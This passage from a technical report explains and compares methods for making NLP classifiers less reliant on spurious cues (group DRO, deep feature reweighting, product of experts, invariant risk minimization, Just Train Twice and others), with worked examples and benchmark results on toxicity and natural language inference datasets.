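Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, and η is 0.5. The algorithm draws a harmless comment that mentions gay people. The model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.135, so the loss is 2. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(1) = 0.68, and the total becomes 1.43. Dividing by the total gives this group a weight of 0.475 and the other three 0.175 each. If the next comment comes from another group and has a loss of 0.1, that group's weight rises only to 0.182. Groups on which the model keeps failing therefore come to dominate the training.

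On MultiNLI, group DRO at first barely improved on ERM. After 20 passes through the data, BERT's accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ERM. Both models had fitted nearly every training example, and a model with zero training loss minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss on the training data. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after three passes, before the model could memorize the rare groups, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

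A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. On MultiNLI this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM, apparently because the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so such weights may not exist.

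The groups do not have to be exactly right for the method to help. One experiment on the CelebA photographs, where hair colour correlates with gender, replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the original groups and 37.8% with ERM.

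Group DRO has trouble with overlapping groups, such as the 16 in CivilComments-WILDS. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) therefore used four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.9%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.9%. But they add that balancing toxic and harmless comments does about as well, so the identity labels seem to have contributed little.

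### Retraining only the last layer

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) presents *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), a method that needs them only for a small set. DFR relies on the structure of a typical classifier, in which the early layers turn the input into a list of numbers called *features* and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If one feature responds to insults and another to identity terms, a developer can keep both and change only their weights.

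This works only if ERM has learned the intended feature as well as the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training data appeared against water and every landbird against land. The model's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on photographs that included the other combinations. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model scored 94%, almost as high as one trained on grey backgrounds. The original model had learned to recognize the birds but relied too much on the background.

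DFR has four steps:

1. Train the whole model with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Build a balanced set by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data and averaged the weights from ten random draws. They report that examples already used to train the model work less well. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 4.9 and 0.7 points, respectively. Retraining the last layer takes minutes, whereas group DRO requires retraining the whole model for each setting a developer wants to try.

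DFR cannot recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observed that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

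### A second model for the cue

Often a developer can name a cue, such as negation in NLI, but does not want the model to ignore it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, point out that the biases they study involve features the task requires. One of the methods they use is a *product of experts*, which trains the main model together with a *bias-only model*, a small classifier that receives nothing but the cue. Training works on the product of their predictions:

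*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_main(*y* | *x*) × *p*_bias(*y* | cue)

The steps are:

1. Train the bias-only model to predict the label from the cue.
2. Multiply its probabilities by the main model's and rescale them to add up to 1.
3. Update the main model to reduce the loss of this combined prediction.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Suppose eight of every ten hypotheses with "never" are contradictions, one is neutral and one is entailed. The bias-only model learns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The main model starts with a probability of one third for each label, so the combined prediction is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each of the eight contradictions pushes the main model's contradiction score up with a force of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each of the other two pairs pushes it down with a force of 0.8. The net push is 8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0, so the word alone does not move the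 main model towards contradiction. In ordinary training, the net push from the same ten pairs would start at 8 × 0.67 − 2 × 0.33 = 4.7. The main model can still lower the loss by learning *which* sentences with "never" are contradictions.

SCER, a 2025 method, also starts from a suspected cue. It combines a loss that emphasizes the worst group with a penalty on directions in the model's internal representation. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on MultiNLI, grouping pairs by label and the presence of negation, and found that it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.9%. The hardest group had only 87 pairs, so a single pair changed that group's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

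### Several sources of data

When a developer has data from several sources but doesn't know which cues are spurious, a correlation that changes from one source to the next is suspect. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats each source as an *environment* and looks for a representation of the text on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines an *invariant predictor* the same way.

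Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so researchers usually use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize over *f*: Σ_e [ *R*_e(*f*) + λ (d*R*_e(*w* · *f*) / d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

*R*_e is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* multiplies all the model's scores. If making the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there. The penalty is the square of the slope of the loss with respect to *w*. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

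For example, take a cue that points to the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data using only this cue assigns a probability of 0.8 to the label the cue points to, which is a score of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The model is overconfident in the first environment, where the slope is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139, and underconfident in the second, where it is −0.139. The squares of the two slopes add up to 0.038, so with λ = 100 the penalty is 3.8. Using the cue lowers the combined loss by only 0.39, so the total is lower if the model ignores it. A feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments has a slope of zero in each and incurs no penalty.

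Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in almost exactly this situation, with planted words that matched the label at these two rates. They also flipped 20% of the labels, so even a perfect reader would be right only about 80% of the time. In book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, they planted cues of this kind, as well as cues linked to the label by a hidden common cause or by selection. At test time they reversed each cue. The table gives accuracy on the reversed data, first with ERM and then with IRM.

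| How the cue arose | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label generated it | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on in-distribution data, where the cues still worked. It didn't always eliminate reliance on the cue. On book reviews with a hidden common cause, its accuracy still fell from 83.3% to 63.8% when the cue reversed.

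A complete reversal of the cue is the most favourable test for IRM, but IRM may also help after a milder shift. In film genre classification with a cue generated from the label, ERM scored 81.2% when the cue was right about 80% of the time and 14.7% when it was never right. IRM scored 79.0% and 72.8% respectively. If accuracy changes linearly with the share of examples where the cue is right, IRM is more accurate than ERM whenever that share is below about 77%.

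Two further experiments used less artificial cues. Using biographies, Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and made each person's gender match the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. After they reversed this correlation, average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. Attorneys and paralegals remained hard to tell apart, with accuracy of 8.4% with ERM and 47.1% with IRM.

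The other experiment added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman as a sign of praise and Adam Sandler as a sign of criticism. A strong penalty (λ = 100) raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% when no name was present. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) gave about the same overall test accuracy as ERM (74.5% compared with 73.9%) and reduced the effect of misleading names only slightly. The influence of a name that carries meaning from pretraining seems harder to remove without losing useful information.

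Earlier results on text were much less encouraging. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage over ERM on the natural shifts in WILDS. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which IRM helped little when the environments were MultiNLI's genres, but did better when the environments were built to differ in how common a known bias was. The genres are probably a poor choice because the crowd workers' cues carry over between them. If "not" predicts contradiction about equally well in fiction and in government documents, the IRM penalty does little to separate it from the intended feature.

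The positive results also come from a simplified setting. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear layer on top, which allowed a clean comparison with ERM but is not how developers usually train a classifier. A large model trained in full may satisfy the penalty and still fail on new data. Theory does little to rule this out. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original paper's main guarantee covers linear models with sufficiently diverse environments.

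For toxicity classification, Wikipedia and Civil Comments could serve as IRM's two environments. The correlation between "heterosexual" and toxicity differs clearly between the two sites, so IRM could reduce the classifier's reliance on the word. It would help less with "gay", which correlates with toxicity on both. Because the sites had different annotators, IRM might also discard a useful word that one group judged more strictly.

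### Learning from an ordinary model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses neither group labels nor a named cue to train the model. Liu and colleagues assume that a model which has picked up a shortcut will misclassify many of the examples that contradict it:

1. Train a first model with ERM, and stop before it has fitted all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
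3. Train a second model on all the data, but repeat each collected example λ_up times.

The second model therefore minimizes

λ_up × (sum of losses on the first model's errors) + (sum of losses on all other examples).

In the example of 1,000 invented comments from the start of this report, a first model that flags every identity mention gets 80 comments wrong: the 30 harmless ones with a mention and the 50 toxic ones without. In the original data, 62.5% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 5.4% of the others. If each of the 80 errors counts five times, these shares become 25% and 22%, so a mention predicts almost nothing. If each counts twenty times, they become 8% and 53%, so a mention is strong evidence that a comment is harmless. The method can therefore create the opposite shortcut if λ_up is too large.

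With JTT, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 3.8 points respectively. The collected errors included 97% of the training comments in the worst CivilComments group, but these made up only 7.8% of the errors, so most of the extra weight went to other comments. This may not matter much, because worst-group accuracy in the bird data depended mainly on how many errors came from each group. It fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each error for a random photograph from the same group.

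JTT still needs group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose when to stop the first model and how large to make λ_up by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labeled set can be small, though. With 119 validation photographs, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on the birds.

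Two other methods work without a list of cues. NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), the regularization method of Chew and colleagues, reduced errors by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the pretrained model. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) mix the internal representations of typical examples with those of counterexamples that have the same label. They report better accuracy on counterexamples than with ERM in several language understanding tasks, without a loss on typical examples.

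### The same methods on toxicity and NLI

Most of the papers introducing these methods report gains in their own evaluations, so a direct comparison is valuable. Ravuru and Srivastava ran one in 2026 with BERT and RoBERTa, using the cues that UNMASK had found. They ran each cue's program over the training data to group the examples by cue and label, so nobody had to mark identities by hand. The comparison also included LEACE, a 2023 method that removes the directions associated with a cue from the model's representation.

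| Method | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% | 51.3% | 75.1% |
| DFR's groups, whole model retrained | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts, reweighted | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
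| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% | 59.6% | 75.3% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% |
| JTT | not run | not run | 58.2% | 72.5% |

(The HANS figures for DFR come from a version with a different penalty on the weights. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their main version as no better than ERM on NLI.)

DFR did best on CivilComments with both models. The reweighted product of experts, which gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label, did best on HANS. Its 12.6-point gain with BERT is large, but its lead over the plain product of experts is well within the variation between the three training runs. Accuracy also remained low on HANS pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, rising only from 1.4% to 19.3%.

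JTT raised BERT's score on HANS but lowered RoBERTa's. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out for CivilComments because BERT's error rate, about 3%, was too low for the second stage to work. Liu and colleagues had got it to work on that dataset, which shows that JTT depends heavily on how the first model is trained.

### Why the ranking reverses

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of cue. In toxicity data, identity terms mostly point to one label, and the frozen layers already separate toxic from harmless comments fairly well, so a new last layer can correct much of the problem by changing a few weights. In NLI, the cues are patterns of overlap, negation and length spread across three labels. A model has to represent who paid whom to recognize that "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Retraining the last layer cannot add that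 information if the features lack it, but a product of experts retrains the whole model and can change the features.

Retraining all of BERT on DFR's balanced groups gained 4.4 points on HANS, which fits this explanation well, since the groups helped somewhat once the earlier layers could change. Relying less on a cue does not guarantee better answers, however. DFR reduced the average effect of editing the cues out of NLI pairs by 62% and the product of experts reduced it by 52%, yet only the product of experts did better on HANS.

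The choice of data may also be part of the reason. Ravuru and Srivastava drew their balanced groups from the training data, while Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out data works better. With held-out data and groups defined by negation, Kirichenko and colleagues had improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by nearly nine points. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, DFR lowered it from 62.1% to 37.9%. The experiment shows that this version of DFR fails on NLI, but not how much a held-out set would help. DFR was also unstable in their experiment. With the penalty that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs.

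### What improved on CivilComments?

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9 points for BERT and 16.5 for RoBERTa without human identity labels, to about the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with them. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about identity shortcuts than it appears, because BERT's worst group under ERM was *toxic* comments about Christians, and a method can raise that score only by catching more of them. Average accuracy with DFR fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, as one would expect if the model had also become more likely to flag comments in general.

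Results with a simpler list of cues support the same conclusion. When Ravuru and Srivastava built DFR's groups from the ten words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, BERT still reached 64.8% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Those groups contained no information about identity, but they did balance toxic and harmless comments. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, five quite different methods scored between 68.9% and 70.1% on CivilComments, close to the 69.2% that Koh and colleagues had got from DistilBERT just by balancing the labels. UNMASK's cues may well add something beyond label balancing, but measuring how much would require running DFR with only the labels balanced.

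The product of experts had a clearer effect on identity mentions. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with this method on UNMASK's cues and on three simpler lists. Compared with the average of the simpler lists, UNMASK's cues improved accuracy on harmless comments about all eight identities by 0.1 to 6.1 points, with the largest gains for comments about Black and LGBTQ people, but reduced accuracy on toxic comments about all eight by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The benchmark's score, worst-group accuracy, was lower with UNMASK's cues (66.0%) than with the PMI list (69.3%) because the worst group again consisted of toxic comments.

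Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that UNMASK's cues suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. Mentions of identity had pushed some harmless comments over the threshold but had also helped the model catch abuse, so weakening the link reduces false alarms and lets more abuse through. Raising the threshold for all comments would have the same two effects. The average over the 16 groups was nearly the same for both, 77.6% and 78.1%, which fits a trade-off between two kinds of error better than a general improvement.

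### Choosing a method

A developer who knows the groups and has some labeled examples can try DFR first, because it takes little compute and leaves the original model intact. For cues that involve the relation between two sentences, a product of experts has worked better. The tradeoffs in the table are changes in average or in-distribution accuracy with BERT, unless otherwise noted.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | Where it has worked |
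|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data, and early stopping or another limit on memorization | 1.4 points on MultiNLI, 3.7 on CivilComments | MultiNLI with negation groups; CivilComments, where balancing labels did about as well |
| DFR | A trained model and a small balanced set, with groups from people or from programs | Minutes of computing; 1.6 to 4.9 points on CivilComments | CivilComments; MultiNLI with held-out data, but not HANS |
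| Product of experts | A suspected cue and a small model that uses only the cue | About 1 point on MultiNLI; more missed abuse on CivilComments in one comparison | HANS, with large differences between runs |
| SCER | A suspected cue | About 1 point on MultiNLI | MultiNLI with negation groups; smaller gains on CivilComments |
| IRM | Several sources in which the cue differs in strength | 2.2 to 11.7 points with a frozen DistilBERT | Planted cues and gender in biographies; little benefit on natural NLI genres |
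| JTT | Group labels for a validation set | Two rounds of training and careful tuning; 1.5 points on CivilComments, 3.8 on MultiNLI | CivilComments and MultiNLI; mixed results on HANS |
| NFL | A pretrained model | A limit on how far the model can adapt to the task | Reviews with planted word cues |
| Interpolated learning | A way to find counterexamples | An extra step to find and mix them | Several language understanding tasks |
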